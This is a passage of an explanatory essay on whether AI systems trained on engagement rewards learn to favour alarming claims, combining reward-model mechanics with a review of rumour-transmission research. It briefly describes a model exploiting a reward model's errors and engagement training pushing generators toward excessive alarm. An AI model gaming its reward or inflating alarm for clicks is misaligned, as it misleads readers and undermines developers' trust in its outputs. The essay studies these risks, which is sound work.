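# Negative rumours and engagement rewards: do AI systems trained for engagement favour alarming claims?

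## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People often pass on negative rumours more readily than positive ones. Many AI systems, including chatbots, programs that write advertisements and software that orders social media feeds, now learn from what people click, share or approve of. Together, these facts raise the worry that a system rewarded for human attention will learn to produce or spread alarming claims because such claims attract attention. This inference is plausible, but it has several steps, and evidence for one step gives little support to the others.

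Take a small invented case. A town tests sixty kitchen taps for lead. Two samples come back over the limit, fifty-eight come back under it, and the water company plans to retest the two houses within a week. The local news site has a language model write the headline, and the model offers a neutral one, an alarming one and a reassuring one:

- "Two of 60 taps exceed lead limit; company to retest both this week"
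- "Lead in our water: is your family drinking it?"
- "Town's tap water gets good marks in lead test"

The site shows each headline to 10,000 readers. Suppose 200 click on the neutral one, 300 on the alarming one and 150 on the reassuring one. The click-through rates, which are clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown, are then 2%, 3% and 1.5%. Training the model to raise this rate will push it towards the alarming headline.

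Real readers might behave quite differently from these invented ones, but whatever they did, the score would not take into account how many taps were contaminated. If fifty-eight taps had failed instead of two, the alarming headline might have earned the same 3%, even though it would then have been the most responsible of the three.

### Rumours, bad news and alarm

A rumour is an unverified claim that circulates because people think it matters. It may prove true or false. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) distinguish rumours by their insecure evidence, which a true claim can also have. Their example is the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, when people traded guesses about what had destroyed the city. One guess was a fine mist of gasoline, and another, which was correct, was energy released by splitting small particles.

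Their full definition also says that rumours arise "in contexts of ambiguity, danger or potential threat". This makes psychological sense, since people who already know what is going on have less need of rumours. But it makes it harder to tell whether bad rumours outdo good ones, because dangerous situations produce more bad news to begin with. The looser definition does not assume that there is more bad news than good.

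The neutral headline about the taps is not a rumour under either definition, because laboratory results support it. The claim becomes a rumour at about the point where a resident tells a neighbour "they found lead in the water" and the neighbour, who has never seen the results, tells somebody else. A click on the rumour counts the same as a click on the headline.

Valence is whether a claim reports something good (positive) or bad (negative). An alarming claim is a negative claim that a harm is present or coming. Many negative claims are not alarming, such as one that DiFonzo and Bordia mention, in which a man who was angry at his boss spread a false story that the boss had herpes. The story did not warn the public of a harm. A rumour that a dam is about to burst is alarming, and it gives its hearers the chance to leave town. Rumour researchers have long made some of these distinctions, separating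 dread rumours about feared events, wish rumours about hoped-for ones, and wedge-driving rumours, which disparage another group of people, with or without a threat.

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer distinguish information about danger from other negative information, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*. A preference for warnings and a preference for bad news in general are different hypotheses. If a feed fills up with sad stories and furious arguments, that shows it has become more negative, but not whether it has become more alarming.

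An alarming claim can be true, and US drinking-water law sometimes requires one. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), water suppliers have 24 hours to notify people who may drink the water when a situation could affect human health immediately. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out two less urgent tiers of notice, one for other situations that could seriously harm health and one for the remaining violations. These tiers are a rough example of alarm in proportion to evidence.

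In Flint, Michigan, officials failed to heed an alarm that was true. Residents complained about their water for months, and outside experts produced evidence of a problem. The governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from two state departments until October 2015, when the departments acknowledged the extent of the lead contamination, according to the official findings reported in Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016). Planetizen's harsher summary, *Independent Task Force Blames State Government for Flint Water Poisoning*, says the agencies worked to discredit and dismiss the people who raised the alarm. Software that filtered alarming claims out of Flint's news in the summer of 2015 would have made things worse.

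The concern is excess alarm, meaning the alarm in an output beyond what its source or the evidence warrants. The headline "is your family drinking it?" has a lot of excess alarm because it omits the fifty-eight clean taps and implies that every household is at risk. If fifty-eight taps had failed, the same words would have little or none. Judging excess alarm therefore requires comparing the output with its source. The reassuring headline has the opposite fault, since it leaves out two houses with lead in the water. The comparison is fairly easy with laboratory results. With a forecast about a war or an epidemic, two careful judges could disagree about how much alarm the evidence supports, and any measurement will reflect their disagreement.

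### From a click to a reward

Engagement is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, shares, replies, reactions, time spent or return visits. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) define it as behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is loose. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user might reply to a post out of anger or click on it just to learn more. A resident who clicks on the alarming headline may only want to know whether her street is on the list, but her click still counts in the headline's favour.

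The reward signal is the number that training tries to raise. Developers often can't use engagement for this directly, because a headline that nobody has seen yet has no clicks. Instead, they train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer or engage with, and use it to score another model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward model's purpose as creating a single number that training can then optimise.

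The closest real parallel to the headline case is an advertising tool at Meta, which Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe. Advertisers on Facebook often test several texts for one advertisement while the image, title and target audience stay fixed. The researchers took such texts in pairs, marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text a score $r$ and sets the probability that text $a$ beats text $b$ at

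$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two texts with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the texts that won are rated as likely winners. If alarming headlines usually win, the reward model will give high scores to alarm or to something that often accompanies it, such as a question mark or the word "your", and it may be impossible to tell which from the pairs alone.

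The last term is the reference model, the language model as it stands before the training under discussion. It serves first as a baseline. If a model already wrote alarming headlines before anyone trained it on clicks, the clicks did not cause them. It also has a part in the training itself. Jiang and colleagues trained their ad writer to maximise the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha \, \text{length}(y)$$

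Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the text the model writes, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The final term penalises length, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The middle term is there because a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This penalty applies to any movement away from the reference model, whether or not the text becomes more alarming.

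The baseline can change between rounds of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned its chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement over many rounds. The reference model was a running average of the initial and intermediate versions, so it could already include some engagement training. Measuring the total effect of that training requires a comparison with the model from before the first round.

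### The inference in four links

With these terms the worry can be stated as a chain:

1. People transmit negative claims more readily than comparable positive ones.
2. Engagement metrics record that preference.
3. Training on those metrics shifts a system's outputs towards alarm.
4. The shifted outputs reach people.

All four links have to hold. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance.

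The claim about people would fail if negative rumours spread further only because they concerned more important things. News of a bursting dam will spread further than news of a pleasant weekend, but that doesn't show an effect of valence, because the dam also matters more. A fair comparison needs good and bad news of similar importance and plausibility. The claim could also be true in a way that doesn't support the argument, for instance if people enjoyed scandal but had no particular interest in warnings.

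Even if people do prefer to pass on bad news, a given metric may not capture this. Clicking is different from telling a friend, and people click before they have read the story. They may also warn a neighbour in person, which no platform records. A "love" reaction suits a story about a rescued dog better than one about lead in the water. So one metric might favour an alarming headline while another favours a reassuring one, even when the readers and the facts are the same.

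Training can enlarge a small preference, but it may not make the model's outputs more alarming. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its reference. If the reference model almost never writes an alarming headline, training will rarely have one to reward. Shortening a sentence or mentioning a discount may be the easiest way to get more clicks. Developers also add other rewards and safety rules, which may discourage alarming text. Training might also shift the outputs towards sad or angry text that warns of nothing, and that change wouldn't show that it favours alarming claims.

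Finally, people and filters can change or block a model's output before it reaches an audience. An advertiser using Meta's tool can ignore or rewrite its suggestions. An editor at the news site can reject the alarming headline. Nie and colleagues describe automated checks and adversarial testing that a chatbot had to pass before release. Any of these could remove most of the excess alarm, though a checker looking for dangerous or abusive text might miss a slightly alarmist headline.

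AI systems could favour alarming claims even if engagement rewards are not the cause. A language model might write alarming headlines because it learned from decades of them. In that case, removing a reward for clicks would not make its headlines less alarming.

### Writing claims and choosing among them

The systems in question do different jobs. A text generator, such as the headline writer or Meta's ad tool, produces claims. A feed ranker writes nothing and selects among posts that other people wrote. X (2026) describes a current example in the documentation for its For You feed. A model estimates the probability that a user will like, reply to, repost, share or linger on a post, and also the probability that the user will block or mute its author or report it. The ranker then computes

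$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

and puts the highest scores first. Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The arithmetic is an old one for the company. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* explains the same multiplying and adding in the code that X released in 2023, when the service was still Twitter.

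Which post ranks higher depends on the weights. Say a share adds 2 points and a report subtracts 10 (invented numbers again). An alarming post with a 5% chance of a share and a 0.2% chance of a report scores 0.08. A calm post with a 3% chance of a share and no chance of a report scores 0.06 and ranks below it. If the alarming post's chance of a report rises to 0.5%, its score drops to 0.05 and it ranks below the calm one. Neither result requires a rule about alarm. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* notes that the version released in January 2026 ranks posts by predicted engagement rather than by features engineers had specified by hand.

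A ranker can change the share of alarming posts that a user sees, but it can't make any single post more alarming than its author made it. Excess alarm in a feed should therefore be measured against the pool of posts it drew on, or against another ordering of that pool, such as newest first, whereas a headline should be measured against the laboratory results. Evidence that a feed favours alarm is also weak evidence about what a generator would write after training on clicks, because people wrote the posts in the feed.

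Chatbots write too, but for one person at a time, and the reward may come from that same person. Nie and colleagues tried signals such as whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes or gave a thumbs up, although their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. It is hard to guess whether such signals favour alarming or reassuring answers. A resident who asks whether her water is safe might keep typing because the answer frightened her, but might give a thumbs up to an answer that told her not to worry.

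Real products both generate text and select from it. Meta's ad tool proposes several texts, the advertiser picks up to five, and the delivery system then favours the ones that perform best. Selection also happens during training. For the chatbots, Nie and colleagues generated several candidate replies to a prompt, kept the one with the highest reward score if it cleared a threshold, and added it to the training data for the next model, which learned to write the kind of reply that had been selected. To find out whether a generator itself has drifted towards alarm, a researcher has to look at its raw drafts, before an advertiser, an editor or a ranking formula has picked among them.

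## Do negative rumours spread more than positive ones?

In 1991, Walker and Blaine planted rumours of unpleasant and pleasant consequences on an American college campus. The unpleasant ones spread more widely, according to Stubbersfield (2022) in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, a review of research on what people pass on. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) put the finding more strongly in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, writing that rumours of undesirable events spread faster and further than rumours of desirable ones, even when the two are equally important and equally believable.

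If that is right, bad rumours don't spread further merely because they concern bigger things. Another strength of the experiment is that the rumours travelled through ordinary campus life. But it tested only a few rumours, even though a campus provides a large sample of people. With two bad rumours and two good ones, for example, a single unusually juicy story can decide the result. We also can't tell from the result why the bad rumours spread further. Students may have noticed them more, believed them more, remembered them better or just enjoyed telling them.

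*Consumer Responses to Rumors* (Kamins, Folkes and Perner, 1997) reports apparently conflicting results from a survey and an experiment. In the survey, consumers reported hearing and spreading more negative rumours than positive ones. In the experiment, participants were more likely to pass on positive rumours, which also made the teller more likeable.

Both results can be true. Suppose someone hears 80 negative rumours and 20 positive ones in a year, and passes on one in ten of the negative and one in five of the positive. She spreads eight negative rumours and four positive ones. A survey will find that she spreads twice as many negative rumours, although she is twice as willing to pass on a positive one. (The numbers are invented, but the problem affects any survey of this kind.)

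A further experiment by Kamins and colleagues suggests that whether people prefer to spread good or bad rumours depends heavily on whom the rumour is about. People preferred to spread rumours that reflected well on themselves and bad rumours about their rivals. When the rumour concerned a remote third party, they were equally likely to pass it on whether it was good or bad.

For a rumour to spread, someone has to notice it, find it credible enough to bother with, remember it, decide to tell it and put it into words. Negativity bias is the tendency to favour bad news over equally important good news at any of these stages. A bias at one stage may disappear at the next, so it helps to look at each stage separately.

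### Noticing and believing

People searching a display find negative material faster than neutral material, according to Stubbersfield. In a study of news consumption by Trussler and Soroka, people were also more interested in reading negative stories. However, much of the laboratory work on attention uses pictures of faces, which are very different from rumours. Noticing something quickly also doesn't mean choosing to read it, since people might spot an unpleasant item early so that they can look away. When Stubbersfield and two colleagues asked participants to rank urban legend headlines by how much they wanted to read them, legends about threats ranked no higher than legends about social relationships.

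The evidence on belief is cleaner because an experimenter can hold the facts constant. Fessler and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one presenting it as a hazard and the other as a benefit. One such pair, from Boyer and Parren's *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (2015), is that 5% of heart attacks are lethal and that 95% are not. Each participant saw only one version of each fact, supposedly taken from the news, and rated how true it seemed from 1 to 7. The 202 American volunteers rated the hazard versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34. In a second sample of 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

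Fessler and colleagues report these gaps as effect sizes of d = 0.55 and d = 0.58, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Dividing the gaps by the ordinary spread of people's scores gives a slightly smaller effect, just under half a standard deviation. That is a respectable effect for a change of wording, but the gap varied a good deal between people. In the larger sample it averaged 0.43 points, with a standard deviation of 1.06. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of the participants found the benefits more believable than the hazards, although some of that variation must be noise, since each person rated only ten relevant statements.

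The participants may not have been making a mistake. Fessler and colleagues point out that people usually mention a hazard as a warning and a benefit as a tip. Listeners may reasonably treat the two differently even when the statistics are equivalent.

People in the second sample also answered questions about how dangerous they thought the world was. Those who saw more danger found claims about hazards more believable, but not claims about benefits. Fessler and colleagues suggest that such people could be important in spreading rumours of danger, but they didn't measure whether anyone passed the claims on. The relationship was also tiny, with a standardised coefficient of 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation between people.

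Other evidence comes from stories that had already spread. Seven students who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each of 220 popular urban legends described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. They answered yes for hazards 78% of the time and for benefits 24% of the time. In a sample of 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62% and 42%. A negativity bias operating over many retellings would produce this pattern, but so would people inventing more stories about hazards than about benefits in the first place. Data on surviving stories alone can't distinguish these explanations.

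### Retelling from memory

People also seem to remember bad news better than good news, though Stubbersfield notes that older adults often show the reverse. Researchers study how memory changes a story by using transmission chains, in which each participant retells a text to the next. These experiments measure what survives and what changes, but participants usually cannot choose whether to pass the story on.

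In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had 92 chains of four people retell a story containing clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events. Bad events survived better than good ones, and successive retellers increasingly gave the ambiguous events a negative meaning. In chains that preserved more of the bad events, people also tended to make the ambiguous events more negative.

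This second effect may matter more for rumours than the first, because rumours leave out a lot. A neighbour who hears that the water company visited two houses has to supply the reason herself, and the experiment suggests that the reason will become more negative as people pass the story on.

The participants were retelling fiction, so they may have favoured bad events because stories need trouble. In an online discussion among researchers, Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), Piers Kelly asked whether people would have done the same if they had thought the story was true, since a dull story is only worth telling if it is true. Thomas Müller noted in the same discussion that the story had no neutral events for comparison, and suspected that people would have favoured good events over neutral ones too.

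*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) used factual material, which addresses Kelly's worry. The study had 14 chains with eight positions each. Seven chains were about nuclear energy, which risk researchers call a dread risk (uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic), and seven were about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles that together contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person, who saw only that message.

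The source messages were balanced, but on average 74% of the evaluative statements in the nuclear chains were negative, as were 65% in the food chains. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains, while the food chains showed no statistically reliable rise. Each level of dread had only one topic, so the difference could come from something about nuclear power other than dread, such as the politics around it.

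Jagiello and Hills also tested whether showing people balanced information partway through a chain would help. They split each chain into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person saw only the previous message, and in the other they also read the original balanced articles. The articles made the next message more accurate, with a rate of distorted statements of 20% in the informed branch and 61% in the uninformed one. But in the nuclear chains the informed messages were still much more negative than those at the start, and their negativity did not differ reliably from that of the uninformed messages. People who had just read the balanced articles still passed on a lopsided selection of the facts. With seven chains on each topic, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement, so it does not show that balanced information does nothing.

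Prior knowledge did go with less negative messages. Jagiello and Hills fitted an equation that predicts the negative share $n$ of the message at position $p$:

$$n_p = 0.381 + 0.565\,n_{p-1} + 0.188\,R - 0.362\,K$$

Here $n_{p-1}$ is the negative share of the message the person received, $R$ is how risky they thought the topic was beforehand and $K$ is how much they thought they knew about it, all on scales from 0 to 1. The equation accounts for 46% of the variation. Someone who receives a message that is ten points more negative tends to write one that is about six points more negative. If everyone in a chain put the risk at 0.5 and their knowledge at 0.3 (values chosen for illustration), and the equation held indefinitely, their messages would settle at about 84% negative. With knowledge at 0.6, they would settle at about 59%. These are correlations, so giving people more knowledge might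 not have the same effect as their already having it.

The messages also raised perceived risk by an average of 0.13 on the same scale, and by similar amounts for both topics. *How alarm amplifies through social networks* (Bownds, 2015) describes a similar pattern that Moussaïd and colleagues had found earlier. The content of a message gradually disappeared along the chain while the perception of risk grew. So people near the end of a chain can be more worried than those at the beginning but have less information about the risk.

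Stories about people's conduct can survive retelling better when they involve good deeds than bad ones. In ten four-person chains, participants retold short vignettes, some of which involved a deliberate kindness or a deliberate wrong, such as someone slashing a bicycle tyre instead of a thorn puncturing it. Vignettes with more moral goodness survived better, while moral badness gave no advantage. A second experiment had the same result. In the first experiment, however, vignettes that evoked disgust or anger survived better than happy ones.

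Real rumours may also be distorted less than laboratory ones. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour and found no sign of distortion, although laboratory chains had led them to expect it. Perhaps people outside the laboratory hear a rumour several times and can compare versions. In a laboratory chain, each person normally hears the rumour once, from one other person. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a methods paper on such experiments, describes evidence that transmission improves when people learn from two different sources instead of twice from the same one.

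### Danger compared with other bad news

In *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018), Blaine and Boyer tested for a threat bias, a preference for information about danger rather than bad news in general.

According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), the researchers wrote descriptions of hair dye, running shoes and acne medication. Each description had two sentences about a danger, two about some other drawback and four neutral ones. Twenty-five online volunteers each chose seven of the eight sentences to share. The surviving seven went to another 25 people, who chose six, and so on for five rounds. Nobody had to remember the text, so the experiment measured only what people chose to pass on.

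The dangers survived best, ahead of the other drawbacks and well ahead of the neutral sentences. They still came first when the text called them rare or gave them a 2% probability. When the researchers added positive sentences about benefits that almost always occurred, the dangers still came first, with the benefits close behind. In a separate test, people chose what they wanted to learn more about. They chose the unlikely dangers 63% of the time, the other drawbacks 38% of the time and the likely benefits 34% of the time.

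That is good evidence that people treat danger differently from other bad news, but weaker evidence that they like to spread alarm. The participants had to share something, and a warning that a hair dye may burn the scalp is probably the most useful sentence on the page for a friend who is about to use it.

The threat bias is harder to find when people can choose not to pass a story on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested the same stories with and without that choice, in preregistered experiments that he ran twice. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In the first experiment, 1,080 British participants retold the stories in chains of three. They transmitted a larger proportion of the negative and threatening versions than of their neutral counterparts, with coefficients of 0.126 and 0.098 respectively. If the model used the untransformed proportion,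 the advantages are about 13 and 10 percentage points.

In the second experiment, 1,200 people said whether they would share the stories on social media. The negative version roughly doubled the odds of sharing anonymously, which would raise a 20% chance to about 32%, and the effect on sharing among friends was similar. The threatening version made no reliable difference in either setting. Acerbi compared negative stories with neutral ones, so his results can't show that people share negative stories more than positive ones. He also used only one story for each type of content, and a different threatening story might have been shared more.

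The evidence on disgust is even more mixed. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, a study of urban legends by Heath, Bell and Sternberg, people were more willing to pass on the more disgusting stories. Stubbersfield reports that Eriksson and colleagues later found the same preference in an American sample but not in an Indian one, where people preferred stories that evoked happiness and surprise. In Acerbi's experiments, disgusting details gave no advantage in retelling, and people were slightly less willing to share them anonymously.

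Boyer also co-wrote *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions* (van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018), which reports six online studies. In the first two, Americans more often chose to pass on positive, calm vignettes than negative, exciting ones about threats and social interactions. The vignettes described past events rather than giving instructions for a product. One plausible explanation is that people pass on information about danger when the listener can act on it, but nobody seems to have tested this experimentally.

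### Reluctance to bring bad news

Psychologists have known for decades that people dislike delivering bad news, a tendency called the MUM effect. In the experiment behind *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010), 114 participants told a stranger his or her test score, which the researchers had made up. The lower the score, the longer participants waited before speaking and the more reluctant they were. Their delay and reluctance for middling scores fell in between, so they seem to have been both eager to give good news and unwilling to give bad.

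*Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences* (Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke, 2001) attributes much of this apparent contradiction with the rumour research to two differences between the situations. A failed test is definite, whereas a rumour usually concerns something that may or may not happen. The recipient in the reluctance experiments is also often a stranger, whereas people tell rumours to their friends. In three experiments, participants passed on bad news more often when its consequences were still uncertain and when the recipient was a friend. Neither factor affected how often they passed on good news. Both effects came largely from how morally responsible participants felt for telling the recipient.

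It is more urgent to tell a friend that her house might be on fire than that it has burnt down, because she may still be able to do something about it. Most alarming rumours are also warnings that people could still act on, so the reluctance to bring bad news may hold them back less than it holds back other negative news.

The audience matters in chain experiments too. Fay and colleagues varied the social setting in which participants passed on a story. According to Stubbersfield, negative content had an advantage when people wrote with no audience or for someone absent, but not when the receiver was present. The explanation is that people want to make a good impression when they talk face to face. Posting to an unseen public is more like writing with no audience or for an absent one than like talking face to face, although followers can still reply and judge.

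Some frightening stories don't spread even within a community. Peters, Kashima and Clark found that Australian students were unlikely to pass on a story about the random beating of a fellow student, according to *OMG I have to tell you the social science of sharing*. Group membership can also reverse the preference for negative rumours. Bordia and DiFonzo found that people preferred to share negative rumours about their own group when talking to a fellow member, but preferred positive rumours about another group when talking to one of its members. Political rumours are a special case, because the teller and listener are usually on the same side.

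### Proposed causes

The most popular explanation is that missing a danger costs more than heeding a false alarm. Fessler and colleagues compare it to a smoke detector, which manufacturers set to go off for burnt toast because the opposite error could kill someone. The reasoning is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is true, $M$ the cost of ignoring a true one and $F$ the cost of heeding a false one. Heeding the warning is worthwhile when

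$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a week's bottled water costs £10 and drinking contaminated water would do £990 worth of harm, it is worth buying the bottles whenever a rumour of contamination has more than about a 1% chance of being true. With rumours of benefits, missing a real opportunity is sometimes worse than chasing a false one, and sometimes better. Fessler and colleagues argue that natural selection therefore made people more ready to believe warnings than rumours of benefits.

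This calculation justifies acting on an unlikely warning, but not thinking it likely. A person could buy the bottled water while correctly believing that the tap is almost certainly fine. Evolution may have made warnings feel true because that was a simpler way to get people to act on them. The belief experiments fit that idea, but the calculation alone doesn't require it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why people decline to share some vignettes that involve threats.

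A second explanation is arousal, the state of being stirred up, whether by fear, anger or delight. Stubbersfield and colleagues found that the arousal a legend produced predicted how faithfully people retold it, while the particular emotion did not. If this explanation is right, bad news does well because it tends to be more arousing, and equally arousing good news should do just as well. But participants in the study by Boyer's co-workers preferred calm stories, and in the second of the experiments on morally good conduct, people retold the more arousing material less faithfully. It is also uncertain whether bad news is more arousing, because a preregistered replication of a 17-country study found only suggestive evidence that negative news raises skin conductance, a standard measure of arousal.

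Rumour researchers have traditionally used anxiety to explain why people spread rumours. In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) told 24 students that they would have to retake an examination orally. While they waited, half watched a classmate fail it and the other half went over easy sample questions. The anxious half repeated rumours more eagerly. Bebbington and colleagues used videos to raise or lower anxiety in a far larger sample and found no effect on how much negative material people transmitted.

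One of the two experiments measured eagerness to talk and the other measured the choice of content, and they used different sources of anxiety. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, note that worry about what a rumour describes is fairly consistently associated with spreading it, but being in an anxious situation has less consistent effects. For example, a student worried about meningitis will probably ask around about it, but a frightening video won't necessarily make her more eager to spread an unrelated story. Pezzo and Beckstead caution that their conclusions come from relatively few studies.

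Uncertainty probably helps rumours spread, along with anxiety. Schachter and Burdick found that when people were generally confused about what was going on, they passed on a planted rumour much more, and speculated more, if the issue was important. That explains why rumours flourish in a crisis without assuming that people prefer negative ones.

Tellers also have reputations to think about. Boyer and Parren showed participants two descriptions of the same thing by different people, such as instructions for installing a program, and asked which author was more competent. One author mentioned a danger (pressing certain keys might damage the hard disk) and the other wrote a neutral sentence instead. Between 56% and 73% of the 111 participants chose the author who mentioned the danger, depending on the topic. The results were similar when the other author mentioned a drawback rather than something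 neutral, so a negative tone alone doesn't explain them. The preference disappeared for two further topics, where the "danger" was barely more dangerous than the drawback.

People could therefore gain respect by passing on warnings, whether or not their listeners enjoy hearing them. *The cultural ecology of social media* (Acerbi, 2026) argues more generally that what spreads online depends on what serves the people who post it as well as what attracts the people who read it. But looking competent can conflict with being likeable, as Kamins and colleagues' work on positive rumours shows. Someone may pass on a warning to impress her colleagues but leave it out when she would rather be liked.

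The last explanation is that the bias comes partly from frequency. If most of daily life is fine, bad events stand out because they are rare. In-Mind, a psychology magazine, writes that "Rare things hit harder", whether they are good or bad. It cites a 2025 paper by Sperlich and Unkelbach whose title is about why there is no negativity bias in evaluative conditioning, which is learning to like or dislike something by meeting it alongside something pleasant or unpleasant. On this view, the bias should shrink, or even reverse, where bad news is the norm.

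### How large and how general the asymmetry is

None of the measured effects is enormous. An advantage of a few tenths of a point in belief, or around ten percentage points in recall, leaves plenty of good news in circulation. But small advantages accumulate as a story is retold, even if each person changes it only a little. Suppose each reteller keeps 90% of the negative details and 80% of the positive ones. After four retellings, 66% of the negative details and 41% of the positive ones remain. After eight, the figures are 43% and 17%, so a story that began evenly balanced is now 72% negative.

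That mechanism depends on people retelling things in their own words. Someone who presses a share button forwards the text unchanged, without having to remember or understand it. When Acerbi analysed his original experiments and their replications separately, the negative, threatening or disgusting version had a reliable advantage in four of six retelling tests but only two of twelve sharing tests. He suggests that online sharing may be less biased by content than word of mouth, contrary to what many people assume.

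The evidence also comes mostly from American, British and other Western volunteers, many of them students, and the bias may vary between cultures. Stubbersfield describes one study in which Russians paid more attention to negative material than Americans did, and another in which European Americans chose to report more positive memories than East Asian Americans, although the two groups remembered much the same things. The 60-culture sample of supernatural beliefs suggests that a preoccupation with hazards is widespread, but the imbalance there was about half as large as in the Western urban legends.

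The claim that people pass on bad news more readily than comparable good news is fairly safe for stories retold from memory and for uncertain dangers that a friend could still avoid. It is doubtful as a general rule about what people choose to share, because results have varied with the listener, the subject of the rumour and whether people could stay silent.

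## Political rumours and hostility towards opponents

People are usually reluctant to bring bad news, but this hardly applies between people on the same side in politics, since someone who dislikes a politician won't be upset to hear that he took a bribe. Politics is therefore a good place to look for evidence that negative rumours outdo positive ones. The usual claim is that a damaging rumour about an opponent is more effective than a flattering one about one's own side.

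This claim has less support than its popularity suggests. *Rumour and politics* (Coast and Fox, 2015), which is sometimes cited for it, reviews how historians have studied rumour, including their difficulties in defining rumours and interpreting old sources. It does not test positive rumours against negative ones, and few studies seem to compare the two directly in politics.

The claim also mixes up a rumour's valence with its target, since a damaging rumour about an opponent differs from a flattering rumour about an ally in both. Separating them would require comparing good and bad rumours about each side. People with a general negativity bias should prefer bad rumours even about their own candidate, whereas people who just want to hurt the other side should prefer good rumours about their own candidate and bad ones about the opponent.

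### Rumours from fact-checking sites

Shin, Jian and colleagues (2016), in *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election*, began with 82 rumours that at least one of three fact-checking websites had investigated. They dropped those that spread as images and those that were circulating before their data began, which left 57. The rumours included claims that Mitt Romney's campaign slogan came from the Ku Klux Klan and that Barack Obama wore an earpiece that fed him answers during a debate. Forty-four of the 57 were false, eleven were true and two were unverifiable.

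The researchers searched almost 300 million election tweets for these rumours. Student coders spent eleven months reading the matches and found that 330,538 were about the rumours. They also marked whether each tweet endorsed the rumour, rejected it or did neither.

To see whether the spreaders took sides, Shin and colleagues linked any two of the 28 larger false rumours about the two candidates if the same people had endorsed both. A standard clustering algorithm split the rumours into two groups, which matched the anti-Obama and anti-Romney rumours exactly. The people who rejected rumours showed no such split, and many debunked rumours about both men.

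This is what we would expect if people wanted to hurt the other side, since someone who simply enjoyed scandal would have passed on rumours about both candidates. But the researchers couldn't see what each user had read. A Republican who follows only other Republicans will rarely see an anti-Romney rumour, so she will rarely pass one on, however much she enjoys scandal. Retweets made up 65% of the tweets endorsing rumours, compared with 44% of other political tweets, and the rumour tweets used fewer hashtags. So the rumours travelled mainly from users to their own followers, and many users may have seen rumours from only one side.

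The study can't show whether negative rumours do better than positive ones, because 56 of its 57 rumours were negative about their targets. The one positive rumour, which was true, was that Romney had helped a colleague find his missing teenage daughter.

The imbalance may be due more to how fact-checkers choose rumours than to how rumours spread on Twitter. Suppose that 1,000 damaging rumours and 1,000 flattering ones circulate during a campaign, and that they all reach the same number of people. If fact-checkers look into 5% of the damaging rumours and 0.1% of the flattering ones, a researcher who relies on their websites will find fifty damaging rumours and one flattering one, even though both kinds spread equally well. Fact-checkers are also more likely to notice a rumour once it has become popular, so the sample will leave out most of the damaging rumours that failed to spread.

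A few successful rumours can also dominate the totals. The sample had 38 rumours about Obama and 10 about Romney, but the Romney rumours produced more tweets (187,791 against 108,376). At least half of the Romney tweets came from the story about the slogan.

Even the label "negative" is ambiguous here. One rumour was that Tim Tebow, an American football player, had predicted that Romney would beat Obama. The study must have counted this as negative, since the story about the missing girl was the only rumour that wasn't, but Romney's supporters presumably took it as good news. In a race between two candidates, bad news for one is usually good news for the other, so a feed full of negative rumours might cheer its readers up.

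### Negative language within rumours

Another approach is to test whether the more negative messages about an already negative claim spread more. Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023) did this in *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets* for the claim that large-scale fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. They analysed almost four million tweets from a community of 341,676 users who promoted the claim.

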